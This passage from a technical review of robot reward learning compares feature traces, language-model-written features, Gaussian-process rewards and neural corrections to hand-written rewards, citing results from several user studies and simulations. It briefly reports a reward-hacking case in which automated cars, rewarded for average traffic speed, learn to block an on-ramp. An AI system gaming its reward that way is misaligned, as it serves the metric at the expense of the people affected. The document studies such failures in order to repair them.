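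Neither version checks a taught feature before using it. The researchers suggest two checks for future work, which are recalculating the confidence to see whether the new feature list explains the person's input, and showing the person the feature or the behaviour it produces. The first would be easy to add, since the robot still has the original push.

### How well people taught features

The researchers first taught six features themselves on a physical JACO arm. They measured each learned feature's error over 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Height above the table and closeness to the laptop needed only four traces. The hardest feature was passing between two objects, where ten traces taught the network the general shape but not the detail. It learned the detail too when the researchers cut the input from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered.

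The choice of input therefore still matters. When the network received both positions and orientations, it often relied on coincidences between them, which noticeably worsened two features, closeness to a person and closeness to a laptop in a new position. A program that tried each type of input and kept the better one chose correctly about 85% of the time. If the input omits something, such as the position of a hanging lamp, the robot cannot learn to avoid the lamp wherever it hangs, however many traces it receives.

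Because of the pandemic, the study with novices took place online. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others: height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at their side. The features they taught had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features that the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). With 12 people, the second comparison could have missed a real difference. The statistical tests pool the three features, so they don't show which feature people taught worst.

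Participants generally thought the robot had learned the right features. The evidence that they found the teaching easy was weaker, and several blamed the mouse. Those who taught all three features better than average were more confident of success before they saw the results (p = 0.001), so people may have some sense of how well they are teaching.

Whether these features lead to better rewards depends on how many of them the person has to teach:

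| Who taught the features | One feature missing | All features missing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, on the physical arm | More accurate reward than the baseline (p < 0.0001) | More accurate reward than the baseline (p < 0.0001) |
| Novices, in the simulator | More accurate reward than the baseline (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |

The baseline was a neural network that learned a reward directly from full demonstrations. In the first column, it also received the features the robot already had. In the second column, the trace method used ten traces per feature plus one to three demonstrations, while the baseline used ten demonstrations per feature. This gave the trace method slightly more separate movements but about 40% fewer recorded states.

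In the comparison with novices, the baseline had the advantage of learning from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. But experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations used to set the weights on the novices' features, so no novice taught a complete reward.

The researchers also optimised the rewards learned from their own teaching, using 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. With one feature missing, the trace method produced better trajectories under the true reward (p = 0.0001). With all the features missing, it did better only when the reward had two or three features. The paper reports p = 0.0097 for that result, although its F statistic of 5.75 implies about 0.017.

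### A rival that needs no traces

Mehta and Losey reached a less favourable conclusion about traces. Their method, which has no feature list, trains three neural networks to score people's movements above slightly altered copies, and corrections above the pieces of the robot's path that they replaced. The networks also learn from comparisons. An optimiser then searches for the path with the highest average score.

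They compared this method with feature traces on a UR10 arm. The task reward combined distance to a goal with one other feature, which was height above the table, distance from a laptop, or the angle of a cup. Ten simulated people gave one demonstration and 19 corrections to each method. The trace method also received ten traces for each missing feature, in addition to the 20 inputs.

| Features known at the start | Total inputs, trace method | Total inputs, Mehta and Losey's method | Which reward led to better behaviour |
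|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 20 | Equal for the table; trace method for the laptop and cup |
| Distance to the goal | 30 | 20 | Mehta and Losey's method in all three tasks |
| Neither | 40 | 20 | Mehta and Losey's method in all three tasks |

The trace method therefore did worse despite having more input. (One sentence in the paper describes it as learning the missing feature from the first four interactions, which conflicts with the stated ten traces.) When both features were known, the method had no feature to learn and was just a linear reward with the right features, which did as well as the networks or better.

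The result for the table is surprising, because height above the table was among the easiest features to learn in Bobu and colleagues' experiments. With that feature missing, Mehta and Losey's networks did not differ significantly from a linear method that never learned it (p = 0.074), yet they beat the trace method. This suggests that their version of the trace method learned either the feature or its weight poorly, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

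The two groups also tested different things. Mehta and Losey measured how well the robot did the task that the simulated person had just taught it. After 19 corrections to one task, a network could do well by favouring paths close to the ones it had seen. Bobu and colleagues tested their rewards on states across the arm's whole reach and on new starts and goals, where a reusable feature is more valuable. The evidence favours Mehta and Losey's method for a task that the person is willing to correct repeatedly, and traces for behaviour in new situations, although nobody has compared the two methods in new situations.

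No people took part in that comparison. In a separate study, 15 people used Mehta and Losey's method to teach a Franka arm, each giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, which took about ten minutes. The arm generally learned better behaviour than with three other methods that start without features, but the study did not compare the method with feature traces.

Another of their experiments tested how a missing feature affects a linear reward, using 500 simulated people who each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. With all three relevant features, DemPref, the linear method used in the Fetch study, did better than the neural networks. With one feature removed, its behaviour got worse as it received more answers, because it fitted every answer using only the two features it had.

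A reward without a feature list can also lead to extreme behaviour. Mehta and Losey's networks learn mostly from slightly altered versions of movements that people have shown or corrected, so their scores for very different movements are largely guesswork. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safe behaviour unless designers add limits, for example on the arm's speed or workspace. Engineers also have no feature weights to inspect when something goes wrong.

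### Letting a language model find the feature

A language model can sometimes identify the missing feature when the person gives only a demonstration. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) first optimise a linear reward. They give GPT-4o a description of the task, the resulting trajectory and the person's demonstration, and ask which feature best explains how the trajectory and demonstration differ. GPT-4o names a feature and writes code to compute it. The method adds this feature to the reward, relearns the weights from the demonstrations and optimises again. If the new trajectory is still too far from the demonstration, the cycle repeats.

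When the researchers moved the goal, this method scored 0.99 to 1.00 out of 1 in three small mazes and 0.90 in a task where a simulated JACO arm had to keep a cup away from a laptop.

The researchers describe the method as recognising missing features without human input. In their simulations, however, the program decided whether to stop by measuring the distance between trajectories using the true features, which a real robot would not have. The researchers note that a person would ideally make that judgement.

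*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* instead builds its method, FLEX, around the person's comments. Language determines only which features the reward contains, and demonstrations still set the weights. After each comment, GPT-4o makes whichever of the three edits described earlier are needed, in a fixed order. It first adds a missing feature and writes its code, then generalises features that are too narrow to cover the reason it infers behind the comment, and finally masks (removes) features the task doesn't need.

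The order matters because a newly added feature may itself need broadening, and the model should judge relevance only once the features are final.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in simple grid worlds. The first, Peng and colleagues' method, can only add features. The second starts with a long list of features and can only remove them. In the third, the model rewrites the whole list in one step. A comment such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove" might require the robot to add a stove feature, broaden it to all heat sources and drop a feature for the fridge.

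| Edits needed | Add only | Remove only | Rewrite in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

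The researchers designed these scenarios to need particular edits, so methods limited to one kind of edit unsurprisingly did badly on scenarios that needed another. The comparison with the one-step rewrite is more informative because that method could in principle make any edit. It was unpredictable and did worst on the simplest task.

The model made the wrong decision in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of removals when each was tested separately. If these errors are independent, about one comment in six leads to at least one wrong edit, though a wrong edit does not always change the robot's behaviour.

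A second test gave a simulated Franka arm five comments in sequence. In one sequence, the arm carries coffee and the person wants to protect all electronics. The person mistakenly tells it to go near a bowl, then to avoid a laptop, and later to ignore the bowl. A phone then appears in the same place as the laptop. The robot has no feature for the phone, but the person doesn't notice until the laptop disappears, because avoiding the laptop also keeps the arm away from the phone. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two comments and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features built up.

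Twelve people then typed their own comments. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for performing the task (p = 0.035), interpreting their comments (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They did not rate it significantly easier to use. The participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that might have been unsafe on a real one. The researchers later combined the participants' comments with experts' demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each series.

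FLEX doesn't use what a comment implies about weights. If the person says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature and needs a larger weight on it, but the comment doesn't change the weight. FLEX also depends on the model's common sense, so it works less well for unusual personal preferences.

### Reusing features in new situations

Other recent methods help when a feature exists but doesn't fit the situation. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the intention behind demonstrations, then matches unfamiliar objects to familiar ones that serve the same intention. A reward learned with a laptop can apply to a phone without a new comment. In four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT outperformed methods that match objects by appearance or description. But the model may infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and the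 method has no way to abstain when its inference is uncertain. It also relied on written descriptions of every object, which could be less accurate outside the laboratory.

In other cases, a feature's importance depends on the circumstances, as when distance to a stove matters only if the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the hand-designed distance but trains a network to adjust it according to the rest of the scene. The person sees two states and chooses the one that better respects the named feature, or says they are equal. In simulation, this method needed a tenth as many comparisons of overall preference as methods that learned the effect of context indirectly, though it first needed comparisons about the feature itself. The weights keep their usual meaning because the network changes only the feature's value.

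### What each method expects of the person

| Method | What reveals the gap | What the person must know | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | A push that gives a low β̂ | Which feature they meant, and where it is high and low | About ten traces, plus a push or demonstrations |
| Mehta and Losey | Nothing needs to | How the task should look | Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons |
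| Peng and colleagues | A difference between the robot's trajectory and the demonstration | How the task should look | Demonstrations and a short task description |
| FLEX | The person, watching the robot | What is wrong, in words | A comment, with demonstrations for the weights |
| Merker and colleagues | Unusual variation in the demonstrations | How to demonstrate a feature the robot names | Further demonstrations; the feature must already be on the list |

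Traces require the most understanding from the person. Someone who wants the arm to move "comfortably" may recognise the right motion without knowing where comfort is highest or how to move the arm steadily away from it. Strict limits are also awkward to teach with traces, because the feature should jump at a boundary instead of changing gradually. Teaching in words avoids the physical difficulty, but the person still has to identify the problem.

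Neither user study properly tested whether people can notice a fault and work out its cause unaided, as they would have to at home. Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. In the FLEX study, participants had a fixed preference to convey and could replay the ideal trajectory next to the robot's.

### Whether a taught feature can still be pushed to an extreme

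A perfectly taught feature can still produce extreme behaviour. To teach height above the table, the person gives a trace by starting the arm high and lowering it to the surface. The network learns a feature whose value decreases all the way to the table, much like the hand-designed feature that makes an arm drop a cup straight down. If the new reward penalises height strongly enough, optimising it will produce the same drop, because the trace shows which heights are better but not how quickly the arm should reach them.

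The laptop feature is safer because the person stops at a comfortable distance. In the formula the researchers used as the correct answer, closeness to the laptop falls to zero at 30 centimetres and stays there, so the robot gains nothing by moving further away. The traces contain no states beyond that point, so the network has to extrapolate. It extrapolated well in the researchers' tests, but an engineer should check how the feature behaves beyond the end of the traces.

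Although each trace runs in one direction, a set of traces can teach a peaked feature. Suppose someone can move the cup between 0 and 50 centimetres above the table and wants it at 25. They can teach "wrong height" by starting some traces at the top and others at the table, and ending them all at 25. The tilt feature already works this way, since it is lowest when the cup is upright and rises as the cup tips in any direction. However, the person has to think of the feature as wrong height instead of height.

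Traces also leave open how sharply the feature changes, which affects how it combines with others. Take two versions of the wrong-height feature that give every trace the same order. One rises in a straight line on either side of 25 centimetres, and the other is a smooth curve proportional to the squared distance from 25. Both reach 1 at heights of 0 and 50. Now give this feature a penalty weight of 1 and also penalise plain height, divided by 50:

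| Penalty weight on plain height | Best height, straight-sided feature | Best height, curved feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 25 cm | 15 cm |
| 2.4 | 0 cm | 10 cm |

With the straight-sided version, the cup stays at 25 centimetres until the second weight passes 2, then goes all the way to the table, while with the curved version it moves down gradually as the weight increases. The person's traces would fit both versions equally well, so the network's training determines which one the robot gets.

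Features written by language models depend heavily on the examples in the prompt. FLEX's example for the Franka arm measures how far the gripper has come inside a 40-centimetre margin around an object and is zero outside it. A model that copies this pattern will write avoidance features that level off beyond a set distance. The pattern does not help the model express a preference for a middle distance, and none of the example features expresses one.

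The same example averages over all matching objects, which causes a different problem once the model broadens a feature to cover more objects. Directly above a laptop, the feature is 0.4 if the laptop is the only electronic device. With three other devices far away, it is 0.1, so the robot has a quarter of the incentive to avoid the laptop unless new demonstrations change the weight. Adding the values or taking the largest would prevent this.

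A language model can also write a reward that peaks at a particular value when the task has no such peak. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), researchers had a language model write a reward for a simulated walking robot. The reward was a weighted sum of the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height), but it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although the task allowed both. Changing the weights could not have fixed the speed term, because a positive weight penalises fast walking and a negative one rewards standing still as well as fast walking. Someone comparing a robot walking at 1 metre per second with one walking at 2 could have exposed the mistake without knowing the formula.

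## Learning the missing part of the reward from comparisons

Feature traces and typed comments both depend on a person working out what the reward lacks. Some researchers instead keep asking ordinary comparison questions and fit a more flexible reward to the answers. The program then has to infer from those answers alone where the engineer's formulas are wrong.

### One neural feature beside four hand-designed ones

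Katz and colleagues kept their four hand-designed driving features and added a fifth, computed by a small neural network:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + w₄Φ₄(ξ) + w₅Φ₅(ξ)

The reward is still a weighted sum, but training determines the formula for Φ₅. At each time step, the network receives the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. These feed one hidden layer of 100 units. A final hyperbolic tangent keeps the output between −1 and 1, which matches the scale of the other features. This also limits how far the network can outweigh them, since with a weight of 0.5, Φ₅ can raise or lower a trajectory's average reward by at most 0.5.

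Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log P(the trajectory the person picked)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 if it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

Each of the 15 drivers had answered 100 questions. The program trained on the first 70 answers and kept the other 30 for validation. It started from the weights it had already learned for the hand-designed features, then adjusted the network on every pass through the data and the weights on every twentieth pass. It did this 40 times for each driver and kept the five networks that best predicted the validation answers. The researchers then tested those networks on 75 further comparisons, which were the same for every driver.

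The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. If it made no difference, 14 or more improvements out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 studies. The smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement for an individual driver, since 2% of 75 questions is one or two answers. Some of the improvement could also come from the four original weights, which were refitted during training.

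A network of this size has about 600 parameters, far too many for 70 answers to determine. It probably worked anyway because the hand-designed features already explained most of each person's choices. Katz and colleagues tried adding more than one neural feature and found the extra ones redundant. They also warn that a reward made only of neural features might need too much data.

### Drives that differ between people

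With the hand-designed features alone, the best drives for 14 of the 15 people were almost identical. Adding the neural feature made them differ, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. User 13's earlier drive had begun with the car reversing. The new one was safe, but the paper does not mention whether the car still reverses.

The exception was user 3, for whom adding the network did not improve accuracy and produced an unsafe drive. The hand-designed features had already predicted this person's answers better than anyone else's, so the network had little left to learn. A sensible precaution is to keep a learned feature only if it predicts the validation answers better than the original features do, and to watch the optimised drive even then.

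The 75 test questions were poorly suited to catching this kind of failure. Like the training questions, they compared two trajectories that were each optimised for some weighting of the four hand-designed features, so nobody judged the driving that the new feature favours. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between learning the feature and asking new questions, which would let people reject such driving.

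For user 1, the researchers plotted the feature the network had learned, which largely resembles the hand-designed features but with different shapes. It peaks sharply when the car points straight down the road and falls quickly to its minimum as the car turns. The hand-designed heading feature falls more gradually and treats facing backwards as worse than facing sideways. The learned feature is also low near the other car and outside the lanes, and highest just to the left of the other car, which the researchers interpret as a preference for keeping up with traffic.

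However, the network received only the straight-line distance between the cars, so it could not distinguish a car ahead from one behind, and the plot was symmetrical. Katz and colleagues then added a fifth input, the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed. With this input, user 1's feature was higher in front of the other car than behind it, but other people's features did not all change in the same way. The fifth input is an awkward choice because its sign shows whether the gap is growing, so the network has to combine it with speed to determine which car is ahead. It is also undefined when the speeds are equal. The signed gap alone would have been more direct.

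### Scoring a trajectory by its similarity to judged ones

A Gaussian process replaces the weighted sum altogether. Its starting assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Each answer raises the reward of the chosen trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, and trajectories with similar features move with them. Leaving out a correction that fixes the reward at zero for one reference trajectory, the result has the form

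R(ξ) = c₁S(ξ, ξ₁) + c₂S(ξ, ξ₂) + …

where ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are the trajectories the person has judged. The similarity S is exp(−a × d²), where d is the distance between two trajectories' feature values and a sets how quickly similarity fades. The program learns the coefficients c from the answers.

In the following-gap example, the only feature is g/50 and the person prefers 25 metres to both 5 and 50. With a = 10, the logistic choice model, and a starting assumption that each gap's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the most probable reward has coefficients of about 0.63 for the 25-metre gap, −0.32 for 5 metres and −0.31 for 50 metres.

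| Gap | Reward |
|---|---|
| 5 m | −0.20 |
| 15 m | 0.21 |
| 25 m | 0.54 |
| 35 m | 0.29 |
| 50 m | −0.26 |

The optimiser picks a gap of about 26 metres, which no weight on g/50 could produce. Getting this result took two answers and no new feature. The joint probability of the answers is 0.47, close to the 0.48 obtained with the hand-designed peaked feature.

The same formula gives options far from the data a score near zero. If the car could drop back to 100 metres, that gap would resemble nothing the person had judged, so it would score better than the 50 metres the person rejected. When every familiar option in a scene scores badly, an optimiser can choose an unfamiliar one instead. A Gaussian process also estimates its uncertainty, which is high for unfamiliar options. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, suggest using that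 estimate to steer a robot away from behaviour whose reward is uncertain, but they did not test the idea.

### Mini-golf with two features

The mini-golf task suits a Gaussian process well. A weighted sum of the distances from the ball's landing point to each of the eight targets could give the targets any scores, but someone would have to measure where the targets are. The robot in the experiment did not know their positions. With a Gaussian process, Bıyık and colleagues needed only shot speed and shot angle.

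In the user study described earlier, the Gaussian process predicted people's answers better than the linear reward did only when the program chose its questions to be informative. With so few answers, the model's flexibility was not enough by itself to improve the predictions.

The simulations in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) show when the flexibility is worth having. The tasks were driving, with four features; tossing an object, with two; and controlling a three-link swimming robot, with ten. The swimmer's features were its angles, speeds and motor torques averaged over time, rather than features designed by hand. A program answered up to 200 questions according to a hidden reward that was either linear or a polynomial of degree two.

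The Gaussian process learned the hidden reward better in all three tasks when that reward was curved, while the linear model's results varied widely from run to run. When the hidden reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in driving and tossing but was still behind after 200 questions in the swimming task. Each result covers only five runs.

In the simulations, the program took about 83 seconds to choose each question from a set of 1,000 prepared trajectories, so someone answering 15 questions would wait over 20 minutes. Participants in the Fetch study had complained about waiting 45 seconds.

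A variant for cases where only the best trajectory matters took 0.12 seconds. It always includes the trajectory that currently scores highest and searches only for one to compare it with. In driving and swimming, it at first needed fewer answers to find good trajectories, but in driving the slower method later overtook it. The variant was also worse at predicting people's other preferences. However, it repeatedly shows the person what the optimiser would do, which is useful to an engineer worried about extreme behaviour.

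### The arm test, and why a grid of bumps also works

Levine and Koltun's arm test used demonstrations instead of comparisons. The true reward peaked in the centre of the workspace, and the only information about the arm's position was the two coordinates of its tip.

A weighted sum of two coordinates is a tilted plane, so its highest point is always at the edge of the arm's reach. The researchers optimised each learned reward from 32 new starting positions and measured how far the resulting paths fell short of the best paths in true reward. Of the four methods tested, only the Gaussian process learned the reward.

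A grid of 25 bell-shaped features, each highest at its own point in the workspace, removes this limit because a weighted sum of them can peak anywhere. That is why the linear version did so well with the grid in the navigation task.

A Gaussian process with this kind of similarity is also a weighted sum of bumps, but the program centres the bumps on trajectories it has seen, while the engineer fixes the grid in advance. A grid that suits the task leaves the program less to learn. However, the grid grows quickly with the number of quantities, since five bumps per quantity make 25 features for two quantities, 625 for four and almost 10 million for ten.

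Levine and colleagues tested a different weakness of weighted sums in a highway simulator. The driver they wanted to imitate went as fast as possible but never exceeded twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With separate features for speed and distance to the police, a weighted sum gives extra speed the same value however close the police are. Giving each feature a peak would not help, because the driver avoids only the combination of high speed and a nearby police vehicle.

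The Gaussian process handled the combination. On the training roads, with distances divided into discrete steps, it did only modestly better than the linear methods. It did much better on new roads, so the linear rewards had partly fitted the traffic they were trained on. The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when an engineer already knows good features.

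### Adding a correction to a hand-written reward

Recent work often starts from a complete hand-written reward and trains a neural network to correct it. In *Residual Reward Models*, the hand-written part for a simulated arm penalises the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal. The network's output stays between −1 and 1, much like the feature in Katz and colleagues' study. In simulated arm and walking tasks, with a program answering the comparisons, the corrected reward led to good behaviour sooner than a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

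The correction needs a hand-written reward that at least encourages somewhat useful behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested rewards that lead to thoroughly bad behaviour. In one task, a fleet of automated cars earns reward for the average speed of highway traffic. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the others down.

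Their method differs from the residual model in which behaviours it compares and how it learns from the answers. Each question compares behaviour that scores highly under the current reward with behaviour from a reference source, such as a controller trained on a few examples of human driving. The training rule favours small corrections to the hand-written reward. It discourages any change when that reward already ranks a pair as the person does. When the ranking is wrong, the rule tends to lower the rejected trajectory's reward rather than raise the other's. This suits the problem of extreme behaviour, which is usually selected because its reward is too high.

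Over four simulated tasks, with three runs each, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end. The residual model did worse overall because its questions compared only trajectories that the misleading reward had produced. The evidence was weakest in the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well after the first two rounds, and the residual model nearly matched the method when trained with the new rule.

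Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also optimised behaviour for the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Behaviour stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic-restriction tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin-dosing task, so a repaired reward can still fail with longer optimisation.

### How many answers each model needs

Few reward models need less data than a linear one whose features are right. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best case, in which the reward is linear in p features and the person comparing two trajectories states how much better one is. Comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are then enough to learn the reward. With four features, for example, five trajectories give four independent differences in reward, which determine the four weights. Real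 studies need more comparisons because people answer less precisely and nobody knows in advance that the reward is linear.

More flexible models have used the following numbers of comparisons:

| Reward model | Who answered | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, two features | People, mini-golf | 15 | 74% of new answers correct |
| Four hand-designed features and one neural feature | People, driving | 100 | Better predictions for 14 of 15 people |
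| Gaussian process, eight features | Simulated users of an assistive robot | 413 | 90% of new answers correct |
| Hand-written reward with a neural correction | A program, two-legged walking | 500 | Better walking than with a fully learned reward |

The results are not directly comparable because the tasks and test questions differ. The third row comes from Park and Collins's *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026). Their program uses comparisons to learn what a user of a device such as an exoskeleton wants, in terms of measured outcomes. Reaching 90% took 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen to be informative, and 413 when they were chosen by Park and Collins's method, which concentrates on policies whose ranking is still in doubt. At their estimate of two minutes per question, 413 questions would take almost 14 hours.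 When the test left out close calls, about 50 questions were enough.

The researchers also fitted a linear reward to the same kind of data. It stopped improving before it reached 90%, while the Gaussian process continued to improve. The comparison favours the Gaussian process because the researchers drew the simulated users' rewards from a model of the same type. It confirms that a weighted sum cannot fit a strongly curved reward, but real people's rewards may be less curved than the simulated ones.

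Choosing questions by how informative they are expected to be can also stop helping when there are more features. In Park and Collins' simulations, it helped when there were few outcomes, but with the largest number of outcomes they tried, it needed more questions than random choice. They suspect that it wastes questions on unfamiliar regions where the plausible rewards disagree only because no data constrain them.

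Networks that learn from raw inputs need the most data, typically tens of thousands of comparisons by Bıyık and colleagues' estimate. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) used far fewer. A network that learned each person's preferences for robot movements directly from raw data had an accuracy of 0.569 because it overfitted the small set of answers, while a reward built on features learned beforehand from other human data reached 0.971. The gap was much smaller for the robot's visual signals (0.938 against 0.973) and sound signals (0.902 against 0.940).

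Part of the difficulty is that, to choose good questions, a program must track which of a network's many parameter settings remain plausible. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reduces this work by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions through the parameters. This makes it practical to choose informative questions for neural rewards, but the engineer still gets a network instead of a short list of weights.

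### What happens to the weights

Adding even one neural feature changes what the other weights mean. For some drivers in Katz and colleagues' study, the learned feature favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-designed heading feature cancelled this out. An engineer who saw only the heading weight would conclude that these people cared unusually strongly about driving straight.

A Gaussian process has no such weights. Levine and colleagues' version learns a relevance for each feature, which describes how strongly the reward depends on it. This can reveal that the reward depends on a feature that should not matter, but it doesn't show whether the reward rises or falls with that feature. High relevance for following distance could mean that the person likes short gaps, long ones or something in between.

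The engineer can still plot the reward against one or two features while holding the rest fixed, as Katz and colleagues did. One plot shows the whole reward if there are only two features, but with four or more, each plot shows only a slice, and the engineer's plots may all miss a region where extreme behaviour is rewarded.

### Quantities absent from the inputs

A flexible model can reshape and combine its inputs, but it cannot recover a missing one. The car that could not tell ahead from behind is a mild case. The same network takes input from one moment at a time and has no input for acceleration, so it could not learn that a passenger dislikes hard braking, however many comparisons it was trained on. Two features were enough for mini-golf only because they were speed and angle, which together determine where the ball goes.

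When Park and Collins hid from the model some of the outcomes that their simulated users cared about, prediction errors rose sharply, even though the model was a Gaussian process. Adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. They recommend keeping any measurement that might matter and leaving out those there is little reason to include, which fits the earlier finding that raw sensor readings can mislead a linear reward.

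### When a peaked feature is the cheaper repair

If an engineer finds that a person's preference rises and then falls along one quantity the robot already measures, the engineer can add a peaked feature alongside the monotone one. This adds only one weight, requires few extra answers from the person, and keeps the reward readable.

This approach also works with several quantities. The curved rewards in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations were polynomials of degree two, and a weighted sum could represent them exactly if the engineer added the square of every feature and the product of every pair. This would increase the number of features from four to 14 for driving, which is manageable, but from ten to 65 for the swimmer. The engineer should also restrict the weights on the squares to the sign that produces a peak.

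Sometimes a better measurement removes the need for products of features. A driver may like a gap of 25 metres at 50 kilometres per hour and 50 metres at 100. The preferred distance depends on speed, but both gaps take 1.8 seconds to cover, so a single feature that peaks at a time gap of 1.8 seconds is enough.

A Gaussian process is the better choice when there are only a few features and the engineer can't guess the reward's shape, or when the reward has several peaks. In mini-golf, adding squares and products of the features would let a linear reward peak at one favourite target, but it could not give high scores to two separate targets and a low score to a target between them.

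The flexible model can also help the engineer write the simpler one, since both can learn from the same answers. If the Gaussian process predicts new answers clearly better than the weighted sum, plotting its reward along each feature shows where a peak belongs, and the engineer can add that feature and fit the weighted sum again. If it predicts no better, the shape of the features is probably not the main problem, and a missing quantity or inconsistent answers become more likely explanations. None of these studies tried this procedure, but it would need no questions beyond those set aside for testing.
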